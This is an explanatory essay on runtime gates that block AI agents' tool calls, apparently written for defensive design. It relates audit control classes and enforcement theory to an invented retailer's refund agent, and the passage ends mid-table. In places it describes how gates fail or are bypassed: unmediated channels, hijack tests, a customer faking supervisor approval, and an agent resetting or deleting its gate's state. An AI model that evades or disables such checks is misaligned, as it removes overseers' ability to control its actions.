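# Blocking software agents' actions at run time: which actions can be stopped, and by which controls

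## Agent actions and the four kinds of risk control

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. In most current agents, a person describes a task in ordinary words and a language model works out the steps. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers, update records and pay out money. An agent can do harm in any of these jobs, so an organisation that uses agents will want to know which harmful actions it can stop in advance and which it can only find and correct afterwards.

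Computer scientists have worked out what one program can prevent another from doing by watching it. Auditors and risk managers have spent decades classifying controls, the measures that organisations take against unwanted events. Companies, regulators and vendors mostly describe their safeguards in the auditors' terms. One of these terms, "directive control", involves a confusion that becomes important when the worker is a machine.

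### From request to effect

A language model takes in text and puts out text. To do anything else, it needs a surrounding program, which engineers call the harness. The harness gives the model its task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model then replies either in ordinary prose or with a tool call, a structured request such as "issue refund" with an order number, an amount and a reason. The harness checks that the call is well formed, runs the matching code, and adds the result to the model's input, such as a confirmation of the refund or an error from the payment service. The model reads the result and proposes its next call. The loop ends when the model replies without a call, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps or time.

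An agent's action can be stopped after the model requests it and before the harness executes it. A requested refund, for example, is only text until the harness runs the code. A gate is a check at this point, outside the agent, that examines the proposed action and can block it. If it does, the harness reports the refusal to the model as the result of the call, and the model may give up, ask a person, or try another way to reach the same goal. Instructing the model to check its own work is not a gate, because the model that made the mistake would also decide whether it had made one.

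An action is a step that changes or discloses something outside the agent's own working memory, so not every tool call involves one. When an agent looks up an order in its company's own database, nothing changes and nobody outside the company learns anything. Fetching a web page, however, sends the requested address, including anything the agent wrote into it, to an outside server.

As an invented example, a mid-sized online retailer has an agent that handles customer service and some related back-office work. The agent runs shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) on one of the company's servers and edits the database of orders and customers. It issues refunds through an outside payment provider and sends email from the support address. It also fills in web forms on other firms' sites, such as a delivery company's claim form for lost parcels. These actions differ in how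 much of their effect can be seen in the call itself. A refund call includes the amount, but a click on a "Submit" button does not, and a single shell command may start a script that deletes four thousand files without showing this in its text.

An action can be proposed, executed or committed, and it helps to keep the three apart. The agent has proposed a refund once the model puts out the call. The harness executes it by sending the request to the payment provider. The refund counts as committed when the company can no longer cancel it by itself, and this commit point may come at once or some time later, depending on what the provider allows. With email the two moments nearly coincide, since the retailer cannot pull a message back from another firm's mail server. With its own database the company has much more room: it can put the old value back for as long as it has kept a copy. (Database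 engineers use "commit" for something narrower, the moment when the database makes a change permanent. The retailer can still reverse such a change with a second edit.)

A gate can stop an action before it executes. Between execution and the commit point, the company can still cancel the action. After that point, it has to repair the damage or ask someone else for help. In the theory of runtime checks, an action is controllable if a gate can prevent it, and only-observable if the gate can detect it but not prevent it.

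### The four classes, and the refund power

HM Treasury's *The Orange Book* (2004), the British finance ministry's guide to risk management for government bodies, defines all four classes. It gives an organisation four ways to respond to a risk: tolerate it, transfer it to somebody else, terminate the activity that gives rise to it, or treat it. For the retailer, terminating would mean giving the agent no power to issue refunds, which is more reliable than any gate. But most risks fall under "treat", which the book divides into preventive, corrective, directive and detective controls.

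Preventive controls "limit the possibility of an undesirable outcome being realised". They need only limit it, so a measure that stops eight bad refunds in ten still counts. HM Treasury's main example is the separation of duties: the person who authorises payment of an invoice should not be the person who ordered the goods. To control the agent's refunds, a gate could compare each proposed amount with what the customer paid and refuse anything larger. The company could also arrange with its payment provider that refunds go back only to the card used for the purchase, which would be a preventive control even though the company runs no gate of its own.

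Detective controls identify undesirable outcomes that have already happened. HM Treasury gives stock checks and account reconciliation as examples, and says that such controls suit only cases where the organisation can accept the loss, because they take effect after the event. The retailer might run a nightly job that matches the day's refunds with returned parcels and lists any refunds without a parcel.

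Corrective controls provide some recovery after a loss. One of HM Treasury's examples is contract terms that let an organisation reclaim an overpayment. The retailer would put such a clause in its terms of sale. Contingency plans and insurance are corrective controls too, although HM Treasury also mentions insurance as a way to transfer a risk.

HM Treasury says directive controls are there "to ensure that a particular outcome is achieved". Its examples are requiring protective clothing during dangerous work and requiring staff to have the right training before they work unsupervised. For the retailer, a directive control would be a standing instruction to the agent never to refund more than $500 without a supervisor's approval.

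These definitions are two decades old, and the current edition keeps the classes without repeating the definitions. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, which the British government last updated in June 2025, tells organisations to address risk through "preventive, directive, detective, and/or corrective controls", which may be manual or automated. It also warns, as the 2004 chapter on addressing risk does not, that a control can fail to produce the outcome its designers intended and can introduce new risks. The new risk that a gate introduces is the false block, the refusal of an action that the policy was meant to allow, such as a refund to a customer who returned a faulty kettle.

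### Three classes, or two

Other official schemes use fewer classes. The international standard ISO/IEC 27002:2022, a catalogue of 93 information security controls, has three. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27002*, the standard tags each control as preventive, detective or corrective, depending on the stage of an incident at which it acts, and a control may have more than one tag. *Control Functions*, guidance from the security standards body HITRUST, uses the same three basic classes and defines them by whether a control stops a threat event, identifies it or limits its impact. It also mentions a variant that splits corrective controls into response and recovery.

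US federal agencies work with two kinds of control, preventive and detective. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), issued by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) and effective from fiscal year 2026, distinguishes them mainly by timing. A preventive control avoids an unintended event before it occurs. A detective control discovers the event afterwards and corrects it in good time. GAO includes correction because a detective control's effectiveness depends on how promptly the correction follows.

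*The Professional Practices Framework*, a 2005 handbook from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, gives a third classification. It lists preventive, detective and directive controls and, like GAO, counts correction as part of detection.

| Scheme | Classes | Basis of the division | Where repair belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM Treasury, 2004 | preventive, corrective, directive, detective | purpose of the control | corrective |
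| IIA, 2005 | preventive, detective, directive | effect on desirable and undesirable events | detective |
| ISO/IEC 27002:2022, in ISO27001security's account | preventive, detective, corrective | stage of the incident | corrective |
| GAO, 2025 | preventive, detective | timing | detective |

The IIA notes in its guide to *Standard 2130* that control frameworks have similar components but may use different terms for them. For most purposes, this mismatch is only a nuisance. GAO combines finding and fixing, which makes sense in an office, where a report is worthless if nobody acts on it. For an agent's actions, it seems better to keep the two separate, because they fail for different reasons. The nightly job can correctly flag a wrong refund after the customer has already spent the money.

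The schemes differ more seriously in how they treat instructions. ISO/IEC 27002 and GAO have no class for them, and the schemes that do have one are not very clear about what that class contains.

### What "directive" means

Under HM Treasury's definition, a directive control is supposed to ensure an outcome, but its examples do less than that. A requirement to wear protective clothing works only if workers comply. The other example, training before unsupervised work, closely resembles one that HM Treasury lists under preventive controls, where only trained and authorised people may answer press enquiries. If the two differ, it must be in whether somebody actually turns untrained people away. The IIA defines a directive control as one that serves "to cause or encourage" a desirable event. This covers both cases, since an instruction can encourage the event but causing it takes some kind of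 mechanism.

Audit offices that work with directive controls mostly use the term to mean instructions. The University of Exeter's *Risk Control Types Guidance* (2023) describes directive controls as setting the rules that people must follow, through policy, process or training, and notes that both detective and corrective controls have to follow them up. It describes a preventative control as a "hard stop", such as access permissions in a computer system, and rates such controls the most effective and the most difficult to implement. Wichita State University's *Your Role in Internal Control* also states that guidance alone isn't enough.

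COSO, an American committee whose internal control framework is widely used, separates directives from controls. In its wording, which the University of Arizona's *Control Activities* reproduces, control activities are actions that help ensure that people carry out management's directives. On this view, a control serves a directive, and calling the directive itself a control would be a small category mistake.

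A directive control over an agent depends on the model's compliance. The model receives the retailer's sentence about $500 in its standing instructions, as text in the same stream as the order history, the customer's complaint and whatever the customer has pasted into an email. It will usually comply, but it may misread an amount, treat a customer's statement that a supervisor has approved the refund as the approval itself, or give the sentence too little weight during a long task. The harness does not enforce the sentence, so it executes a call for $900 like any other. The retailer therefore needs someone to check for large refunds afterwards and a way to get the money back, as the Exeter guidance prescribes for directive controls over people.

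Now suppose the company puts the same sentence into a gate. The gate reads the amount in each refund call, looks for a matching entry in a table of approvals that the agent cannot edit, and refuses any call above $500 that has none. The sentence is word for word the same, and it has become a preventive control, because whether a $900 refund goes out no longer depends on the model's compliance. (Somebody first had to settle things that the sentence leaves open, such as whether two refunds of $400 on one order break it.)

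This is familiar to accountants. University of Toledo's *Internal Controls* gives dollar approval limits in a university's purchasing software as its example of an automated control, and a manager's approval of an expense report as its example of a manual one. GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable because they are less prone to human error. The same reasoning applies to agents, but a gate will keep applying a wrong limit, whereas a clerk may notice the mistake after a few odd cases.

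The international standard blurs the distinction in its tags, though apparently not in its text. According to Drata's *ISO 27002*, a compliance vendor's summary, the 2022 edition defines a control as a measure that modifies or maintains risk, and gives the example that a policy maintains risk while compliance with the policy modifies it. But the standard tags its first control, having written policies for information security, as preventive, according to High Table's *The Ultimate Guide to ISO 27002 Changes 2022*.

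The word "rule" also has two meanings. The standard's definition, which ISO27001security quotes, covers any accepted principle or instruction that states what the organisation expects people to do or not to do. A gate's rule is much narrower. It is a condition that the gate can evaluate using a proposed action and the information it has about earlier ones. A gate's policy is a set of these conditions.

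Under the standard, a vendor can therefore correctly list a written policy on the use of agents as a preventive control. But if the harness still runs a call that violates a control on that list, that control is directive for the purpose of stopping actions, even though it is labelled preventive.

### One measure in several classes

Even with "directive" cleared up, the classes overlap, as staff training shows. Nicholls State University's *Types of Internal Controls* lists training seminars as a directive control. RIT's *The Quaestor*, an audit newsletter, lists employee training as preventive, because people who understand the work make fewer errors. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026) lists additional training as corrective, something an agency does after a failure to keep it from recurring. Wichita State University's auditors call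 required training directive but concede that one could argue it is preventive.

These offices probably classify training differently because they have different events in mind, not because they disagree about training itself. The class of a measure depends on the event it is measured against. In New Jersey's example, an agency buys goods from a vendor, and its accounting staff compare the purchase order, the invoice and the delivery records before it pays. The comptroller's office calls this comparison detective, which is correct relative to the discrepancy in the paperwork, because the comparison finds a wrong invoice that has already arrived. The same comparison is preventive relative to the payment, because the agency has not yet paid.

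A gate on an agent is likewise both detective and preventive. It detects a bad proposal, which has already occurred, and prevents a bad execution, which has not. An alarm can also be both. If the nightly job finds a suspicious refund and automatically suspends the agent's power to issue more, it is a detective control for that refund and a preventive control for later ones. Most disagreements over classification are resolved once the parties name the event being detected or prevented. For an agent's actions, the natural choice is execution, so "preventive" means that the control acts before the harness carries out the call. If the company can still cancel an action after execution, the commit point may be a more useful choice.

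OCEG, an organisation that publishes a model for governance, risk and compliance work, makes a more radical criticism. Its paper *A Modern Proposal* argues that preventive, detective and corrective controls deal only with errors and irregularities, which is too narrow for organisations that also want to encourage good conduct and seize opportunities. It proposes three other classes. Proactive controls encourage what is desirable and prevent what is not. Detective controls track both progress towards objectives and violations. Responsive controls reward and reinforce as well as repair and discipline. The paper also stresses that a single control can serve several purposes, and it recommends layers of controls so that a high-risk area does not have a single point of failure.

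The remarks on multiple purposes and on layers seem right, and they apply to agents without much change. The new classes are less helpful, because "proactive" covers both an encouraging instruction and a hard stop, which anyone who wants to block an agent's actions must keep apart. OCEG also dismisses the question of whether a policy or a training programme is a control at all. Some professions count only the check on whether people received the policy, others count the policy too, and OCEG says that arguing about it is "probably a waste of time". That may be fair for managing people, but when an agent has access to the company's money, the difference between the policy and the check determines whether the $900 goes out.

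### A residual-loss example

HM Treasury distinguishes inherent risk, which exists before any control is applied, from residual risk, which remains afterwards. The following invented figures show how the four classes of control combine. The retailer's agent proposes 10,000 refunds a month. Ten of them are wrong, at $2,000 each, so the company could lose $20,000. A gate stops eight of the ten, and the other two, worth $4,000, go through. A later review finds one of these two and recovers 75 per cent of it, or $1,500. The company therefore loses $2,500, made up of the $2,000 refund that the review missed and the $500 it didn't recover from the other.

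In general terms, if *n* is the number of wrong refunds that the agent proposes and *s* their average size, *p* the share that the gate stops, *d* the share of the remainder that the review finds, and *r* the share of the money that the company gets back once it has found an error, then

loss = *n* × *s* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d* × *r*).

With the figures above this is 10 × $2,000 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.375) = $2,500. Each class of control has its own letter. Prevention works on *p*, detection on *d* and correction on *r*. The directive control works on *n*: clearer instructions might have led the agent to propose six wrong refunds instead of ten, which would bring the loss down to $1,500. (The $20,000 is therefore not quite the inherent risk in HM Treasury's sense, because the agent's instructions have already had their effect on it.)

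By the formula, stopping one more bad refund at the gate would save the company $1,250 rather than the full $2,000, because the review would have recovered $750 of it on average. If the review found both of the refunds that got through, the loss would fall to $1,000. Further searching would not lower it, because a quarter of the money can't be recovered even when the company knows where it went. If nothing can be recovered (*r* = 0), detection saves nothing on the refunds it detects.

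HM Treasury advises organisations to record the inherent risk as well as the residual one, because otherwise they will not know their exposure if a control fails. If the gate is out of service for a month and only the review is working, the loss is $12,500, five times the usual $2,500. If the review lapses and the gate keeps working, the loss is $4,000. A manager who sees only the usual monthly figure might conclude that wrong refunds are a minor problem and that the gate is unnecessary.

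Two assumptions are questionable. First, *d* has to be the review's success rate on the refunds that got past the gate, which may be the hard ones. If the gate and the review both use the same order record, an error in that record will get past both, and a rate that the company measured on a general sample of bad refunds would be too optimistic. Second, the calculation uses an average error size. Ten errors of $2,000 and a single error of $20,000 come to the same total, but the gate can't stop eight tenths of a single error, so the company would lose either nothing or most of the $20,000.

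The calculation also leaves out false blocks. Of the 10,000 proposed refunds, 9,990 are proper. If the gate wrongly refuses 1 per cent of these, about a hundred customers a month are denied money the company owes them. The gate then refuses roughly twelve good refunds for every bad one it stops. If each false block costs $20 in staff time and goodwill, again an invented figure, the monthly cost is about $2,000, against the $10,000 that the gate saves by reducing the loss from $12,500 to $2,500. At a false-block rate of 5 per cent, the cost rises to about $10,000, which cancels the saving. HM Treasury has this sort of comparison in mind when it asks that a control offer value for money, and adds that the purpose of control is generally to constrain risk rather than to eliminate it.

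Lost money is in some ways the easy case because it can be recovered. If an agent emails a list of customers and their addresses to the wrong person, a company that notices can warn those customers and stop the next such message, but it cannot undo the disclosure. For this loss *r* is close to zero and the last factor in the formula is close to one, so only better instructions or a better gate will reduce the damage. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, chiefly because they generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources. Losses that nobody can recover are a stronger reason. When managers would prefer a preventive control but cannot put one in place, GAO advises them to strengthen and speed up detection. It calls such situations rare, but they may not be rare for an agent that fills in forms on other firms' websites.

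## What a runtime check can enforce in principle

A gate on the retailer's agent receives each proposed action before the harness executes it and can keep a record of earlier ones, but it has no information about what the agent will propose next. This limits the rules it can enforce, however well it is programmed. Computer scientists worked out most of this limit long before language-model agents existed.

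A monitor is a program that watches another program run. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, distinguishes three uses for monitors. In runtime verification, the monitor only reports whether a run has broken a rule. In runtime adaptation, it reacts to what it has seen, for example by changing part of the system so that an error does not recur. In runtime enforcement, it sits between the system and the outside world and prevents violations. These uses correspond roughly to detective, corrective and preventive controls. A gate is a monitor used for enforcement.

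### Safety properties

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that see a program's steps one at a time and can only halt the program before a step that would break the policy. Firewalls and most operating-system protections belong to this class. Schneider defines a policy as any condition on the whole set of runs that a program can produce. This is much broader than a list of rules about which steps to block, and three features of the monitor's position limit which policies it can enforce.

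The monitor observes only one run, so whether the policy allows that run can't depend on other runs. The program may stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let an unacceptable partial run continue even if later steps could correct it. The policy must therefore treat every continuation of an unacceptable partial run as unacceptable too. The monitor also has to reject a bad run at some definite step, so the violation must be detectable after finitely many steps.

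Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that nothing bad ever happens. In symbols, let *P* be the set of acceptable runs, σ a run, and σ[..*i*] the first *i* steps of σ. Then *P* is a safety property if

for every σ ∉ *P* there is an *i* such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P*.

The retailer's rule against refunds above $500 without prior approval fits this definition. An agent breaks the rule at a particular refund call, and nothing it does later can make that run acceptable. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind cannot exactly enforce a policy that is not a safety property. Some safety properties cannot be enforced either.

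A runtime check can enforce access control, because each forbidden partial run ends with an attempt at an operation the policy does not allow. Most rules people first think of for an agent have this form, such as no deletions in a given directory or no refunds to a card other than the original one.

A runtime check cannot enforce a rule about information flow. Suppose the retailer wants its agent never to reveal a customer's fraud score, and the agent emails a customer that a refund will take five days. Whether this message discloses anything about the score depends on what the agent would have written if the score had been different, but the gate has access only to the message the agent did write. Blocking can even create a leak. If the gate blocks certain emails only when the score is high, a customer who receives no reply can infer that the score is high.

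Schneider notes that mechanisms said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy that rules it out. For example, the retailer could forbid all email to a customer once the agent has looked up that customer's score. This policy is a safety property, and it would stop the leak through email, but it would also block many harmless messages.

A runtime check cannot enforce a promise of eventual service either, but for a different reason. For example, a rule might require that every customer with a valid claim eventually get a refund. However long the agent has delayed, it could still issue the refund at the next step, so no finite run breaks the rule. Theorists call such a rule a liveness property, meaning that any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies it.

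In Schneider's commercial example, once a customer has paid, the monitor stops the seller from doing anything except provide the service. This comes close to guaranteeing the service, but the seller can still stop work altogether. Similarly, once the retailer's agent has accepted a return, a gate could block every action except issuing the refund, but the agent might then do nothing.

### The automaton for "no Send after FileRead"

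Schneider specifies safety properties with security automata. A security automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them, and it rejects a run when the next step has no matching move. His smallest example forbids sending a message after reading a file, using two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". In the first state, every step is acceptable, and a FileRead moves the automaton to the second. In the second state, every step except Send is acceptable, and the automaton cannot return to the first.

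Suppose the agent proposes Send, FileRead, FileRead, Send. The automaton starts in the state "no file read yet", so the first Send passes and leaves the state unchanged. The first FileRead passes and changes the state. The second passes without changing it. The automaton now has no transition for Send, so the monitor halts the program before the last message goes out. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the agent has read a file.

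The rule is crude because it treats all files alike. An agent that has read the company's returns policy from a file can't email anyone for the rest of the run, even if the file was public. A more precise automaton could change state only when the agent reads a file of customer data, but someone would have to specify which files contain it.

Halting an agent over one bad call would often be excessive, and a harness normally reports the refusal to the model and lets the agent continue. Schneider finds that a monitor that can either notify or halt can enforce the same policies as one that can only halt. In the example, the automaton would stay in "file read", and the agent could still update the order database.

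### What the proof assumes about the gate

Schneider's construction rests on four assumptions, and on a real system each of them is something that an engineer has to arrange.

A real gate has bounded memory, but some safety properties need a record that grows without limit. Schneider doubts that this matters in practice. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), which applies the theory to agents that use tools, gives the example of a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient. The gate keeps one counter for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer only if it would keep that day's total at or below the cap. With a cap of $500, the gate would allow one $400 refund to a customer and block a second on the same day. The gate needs a trusted clock to determine the day.

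The gate must also be able to stop the target from producing further steps. This requirement is not trivial, because some of the steps that a policy mentions may not come from the target. Basin and colleagues later based their refinement of the theory on this point.

The gate's input must be complete and correct. Completeness is the older requirement of complete mediation, which is that every action of the governed kind passes through the gate. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the definition of Send must include them all. The retailer's agent can send a message through its email tool, a shell command, a web form or the address of a page it fetches. If the gate recognises only the email tool, it enforces the much weaker rule "no use of the email tool after FileRead".

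*Tether* (2026) gives a similar present-day example, a rule against uploading a copy of a particular data file unless the agent has rewritten the copy since making it. When the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, the rule refers to those operations directly. With a general shell tool, the gate receives each command only as a string of text, so the rule can only approximate the same intent.

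*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) separates voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the policy check itself and may skip it, from enforced compliance, where no action can execute without passing the check. Only enforced compliance satisfies complete mediation.

It is harder for a gate to tell whether its input is correct. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) describe an agent that helps someone renew a passport. The agent checks a draft application and records that it is ready, and the applicant then edits a required field. The application is still recorded as ready, but the record describes the earlier draft. More generally, they prove that a gate can allow exactly the right actions only if it can distinguish, from what it observes, every situation in which it should allow an action from every situation in which it should refuse. If a situation of each kind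 looks the same to the gate, it must refuse in both to avoid letting a violation through.

The last assumption is isolation, which means the target must not be able to change the gate's state or rules. If the retailer runs the gate on the server where the agent has a shell, the agent might reset the automaton to "no file read yet" or restart the gate with an empty history. Even without hostile intent, an agent trying to clear an error might delete the state file because it looks like the cause.

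The gate must also be able to identify forbidden steps, a condition that could mostly be taken for granted in older security work. Comparing an amount with a limit is easy, but deciding whether an email contains personal data takes judgement, usually by another language model, which makes mistakes.

Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes that contained attempts to hijack it, first without a gate and then with one that used a small language model as judge. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4. But the gate blocked 78 per cent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 25 to 18 per cent. In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. A refusal changes what the agent does next, sometimes for the worse. Ray used small models, and a better judge would presumably do less damage,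 but the theorem's guarantee applies only where the judge does not err.

### Several rules at once

When several monitors watch the same program, a run must satisfy all of their policies, because any one monitor can reject it. Schneider recommends building policies this way, from small automata. People can understand each automaton separately, and each can run where its input arises. The retailer could check refund amounts beside the payment code and file access in the operating system, and neither check would depend on the other.

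Removing runs never breaks a safety property, so a stricter rule also enforces any weaker rule that it implies, and the strictest rule, which allows nothing, enforces every other rule. Requiring an agent to satisfy several rules at once makes the policy stricter. If each of ten rules wrongly refuses 1 per cent of proper refunds, and the errors are independent, the ten together refuse nearly 10 per cent. Rules that are each reasonable can also forbid all refunds when combined. This happens if one rule requires a confirmation email before every refund, another requires the agent to read the order file before sending that email, and a third is "no Send after FileRead".

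Later work therefore requires a gate to be both sound and transparent to count as enforcing a policy. A gate is sound if every run it lets through complies with the policy, and transparent if it does not interfere with compliant runs. If *A* is the set of runs the gate lets through and *P* the set the policy accepts, soundness is *A* ⊆ *P*, transparency is *P* ⊆ *A*, and the two together give *A* = *P*. A false block is a failure of transparency. Soundness alone would be almost trivial to achieve, since a gate that blocks every action is sound for any policy that accepts a run in which nothing happens.

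### Edit automata

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a monitor that can do more than halt a program. This monitor, called an edit automaton, can also suppress an action while the program continues, and insert actions of its own. The paper shows that edit automata can enforce strictly more than safety properties.

One of their examples is the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. If the retailer's agent issues refunds under this rule, with a log entry as the audit, a gate that can only allow or halt has no correct choice at the first refund. If it allows the refund, the agent may never write the entry. If it halts the agent, it may cut off a run in which the entry would have come next, so it is not transparent.

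An edit automaton gets around this by suppressing the refund, keeping a copy, and letting the agent continue as if the refund had gone through. It does the same with the actions that follow. When the agent proposes the log entry, the accumulated sequence complies with the rule, and the automaton releases all of it in order. If the agent never proposes the entry, none of the refunds go out. Databases similarly hold back a transaction's changes until the whole transaction is complete.

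An automaton that holds actions back and releases them later can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. A policy is an infinite renewal property if an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. The automaton can safely release the held actions whenever the run so far is acceptable. Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, and so is any policy that requires a series of complete transactions.

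Some policies still cannot be enforced. Suppose every claim the agent opens must eventually be closed, and the agent always opens a new claim before it closes the previous one. The endless run complies, because each claim does get closed. But after the first step at least one claim is always open, so the automaton would hold everything back forever.

The more practical obstacle is that the monitor must be able to fake the action. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, check whether the program misuses it, and then leave the email unsent. The reply comes only after another system has received the message. Time-dependent actions pose a similar problem, since they may have a different effect when the monitor releases them later. A monitor may also be unable to insert an action because it lacks a secret key.

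Ray proves that this obstacle applies to an agent's gate. An edit automaton can enforce the policy that a confirmation eventually follows every payment by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate cannot do this if it must decide on each payment immediately and nobody can reverse a payment. To be transparent, it must allow the payment in the run "pay, confirm". The run "pay, and then nothing" looks the same at that point, so the gate allows the payment there too, and the policy is violated. Under these conditions, a gate can enforce only safety properties for which it can compute which partial runs are still good. Ray also shows that letting the gate replace a proposed action with another does not enlarge the class of properties it can enforce.

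Edit automata are therefore useful for an agent to the extent that its actions can wait. A database edit that nobody will read before evening can wait, but the first payment in a chain cannot if the agent needs the provider's reference number for its next call.

### Actions that a gate can see but not stop

Schneider had noted that a rule with a time limit in seconds can be a safety property and still be unenforceable, because no monitor can stop a clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built this into the theory by dividing actions into controllable and only-observable ones. A tick of the clock is only-observable. An administrator's change to somebody's permissions is also only-observable for most monitors, although the monitor can take the change into account when it checks later actions.

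In the two policies compared here, the clock sends the monitor a "tick" for every unit of time. The login policy forbids logins for at least 3 time units after a failure. Failures and ticks are only-observable, and logins are controllable. In the run "fail, tick, tick, tick, login", the login would violate the policy, because fewer than three full units may have passed if the failure came just before a tick. The monitor therefore refuses logins until it has seen a fourth tick. It can enforce the policy without controlling failures or the clock, because refusing logins is enough to prevent a violation.

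The delivery policy requires that a delivery follow every request within 3 time units. The run "request, tick, tick, tick" still complies, since the delivery could come next. If a fourth tick comes instead, the run violates the policy. The monitor can't prevent that tick by halting the program, because time passes anyway. Refusing the request would avoid the violation, but it would also block runs in which the delivery would have come on time.

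Both policies have simple counterparts at the retailer. "No refund to an account for three days after a fraud alert on it" has the form of the login policy. The gate can't control the alert or the passing of days, but violating the policy requires a refund call, which the gate can refuse. "Refund every customer within three days of the parcel's return" has the form of the delivery policy. This policy is violated when the third day ends without a refund, so the gate can't enforce it by refusing calls. The gate can detect that the deadline is near and alert someone, which would make it part of a detective control.

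Basin and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. A policy is enforceable exactly when three conditions hold:

- every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can rescue and that does not end in an only-observable action;
- a computer can decide which partial runs still have an acceptable continuation;
- the run in which nothing has happened yet is acceptable.

They also show that a program can decide whether a policy is enforceable if the policy is written as a finite-state automaton or in a temporal logic with time limits, but that no program can decide this for all policies written as pushdown automata, which have an unlimited stack as memory. The problem is PSPACE-complete for finite-state automata and EXPSPACE-complete for the temporal logic, so it may take far more computation for the logic.

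Whether a policy is enforceable depends on what the monitor can control as well as on what the policy says. Basin and colleagues give the example of a policy that requires a program, after a failure, to undo its steps in reverse order before doing anything else. A second failure during the undoing violates the policy. A monitor can enforce this policy if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them.

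### Degrees of control

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) classifies actions by whether the monitor can suppress (prevent) them and, separately, whether it can insert (perform) them. It calls an action "controllable" only if the monitor can do both, a narrower use of the term than Basin and colleagues'. Their wider sense covers the top two rows of this table. The retailer's cases are added for illustration.

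| Khoury and Hallé's grade | Gate can suppress it | Gate can insert it | Case at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| controllable | yes | yes | an edit to the order database |
| suppressible | yes | no | a form that needs a customer's own password |
| insertable | no | yes | a pause before the next request |
| observable | no | no | a chargeback by a customer's bank |

Schneider's monitors treat every action as suppressible, and edit automata treat every action as controllable in the narrow sense. Khoury and Hallé show that moving an action to a grade with more control never shrinks the set of enforceable policies. If every action is merely observable, as when a system only logs what an agent does, the only enforceable policy is the one that no run can violate.

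A monitor that can insert actions can also enforce some deadlines. Khoury and Hallé describe one that closes any file the program has left open before the program ends. Similarly, a gate that could issue refunds itself could meet the three-day deadline by paying shortly before it expired, provided the payment service was working. But the gate would then move money without a request from the agent, and if the record of the returned parcel were wrong, the gate would have made the wrong refund.

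### A test for rules

These results imply that a gate that can only allow or refuse actions can enforce a rule only if every violation is completed by an action the gate can prevent. Alglave and Cousot prove a version of this for AI agents. They show that when a policy restricts only the system's own actions, every violation first appears at a step the system controls, so a gate has a chance to stop it. One can test a rule by identifying the last event in a possible violation and checking whether the gate can prevent it.

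| Rule for the retailer's agent | Event that completes a violation | Enforceable by refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $500 without prior approval | the refund call | yes |
| No message after reading customer data | the sending of a message | yes, if every way of sending passes the gate |
| No refund for three days after a fraud alert | the refund call | yes |
| A refund within three days of a return | the end of the third day | no |
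| A log entry eventually follows every refund | no single event | no, though a gate that can withhold refunds could enforce it |
| The refund account never falls below $10,000 | a refund call or a bank's chargeback | only as regards the agent's own refunds |

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because the gate must also be able to evaluate the rule. According to *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), a control is a strong candidate for a runtime check if the event is observable before execution, the rule is definite enough to decide, the business can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late.

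The account balance rule in the last row is easy to misjudge. It describes a state of the world, which Alglave and Cousot stress is different from permission for the system's actions. A gate can enforce the narrower rule that the agent never issues a refund that would take the balance below $10,000. It can't by itself keep the balance from falling below that limit, because the balance also depends on things outside the gate's control, including the customers' banks.

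## Turning an instruction into a rule that blocks

Suppose the retailer's managers decide that the agent may refund no more than $500 per customer per day without approval. A gate can enforce this limit by refusing refund calls that would exceed it, but someone first has to settle several questions the instruction leaves open.

### Designing the refund rule

The rule has to name the calls it governs. The agent has a refund tool, but it could also return money by issuing store credit, or by lowering the price of a paid order so that the billing system refunds the difference. If the managers want the limit to cover all of these, the rule has to list each one. The agent could also run a shell command that contacts the payment provider directly, which is harder to recognise.

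The gate then needs information that the agent can't falsify. The amount in the call is reliable because the harness will send the same figure to the payment provider. The customer's identity is harder to verify, because the agent could attach the wrong customer number to a call and can edit the order database. The safest source is probably the payment provider's record of who paid. The gate can look up earlier refunds in its own log, and approvals in a table that the agent can't edit.

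*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) applies this principle strictly. Its gate takes facts only from tool results and what the user types, never from the agent's own statements, so an agent can't unlock an action by wrongly reporting an approval. The retailer has to be stricter, because its users are customers. A customer's message can establish that the customer wants a refund, but not that a supervisor agreed to one. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested such a case, in which a simulated airline passenger gives false information to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. Agents handled the task correctly at most once in 16 attempts without a gate, and all 16 times with a gate that looked up the booking in the database.

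With the facts chosen, the condition is Ray's daily cap with an exception for approvals. If *a* is the proposed amount and *T* the total that the gate has already allowed for this customer today, the gate allows the call if

*T* + *a* ≤ $500, or a supervisor has approved this refund.

Checking only that *a* ≤ $500 would be easier because it needs no memory. But if a customer reports four faulty items one after another and the agent proposes $150 for each, every proposal would pass that check, even though the total is $600.

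| Refund | Allowed earlier that day | Total if allowed | Limit per call | Limit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
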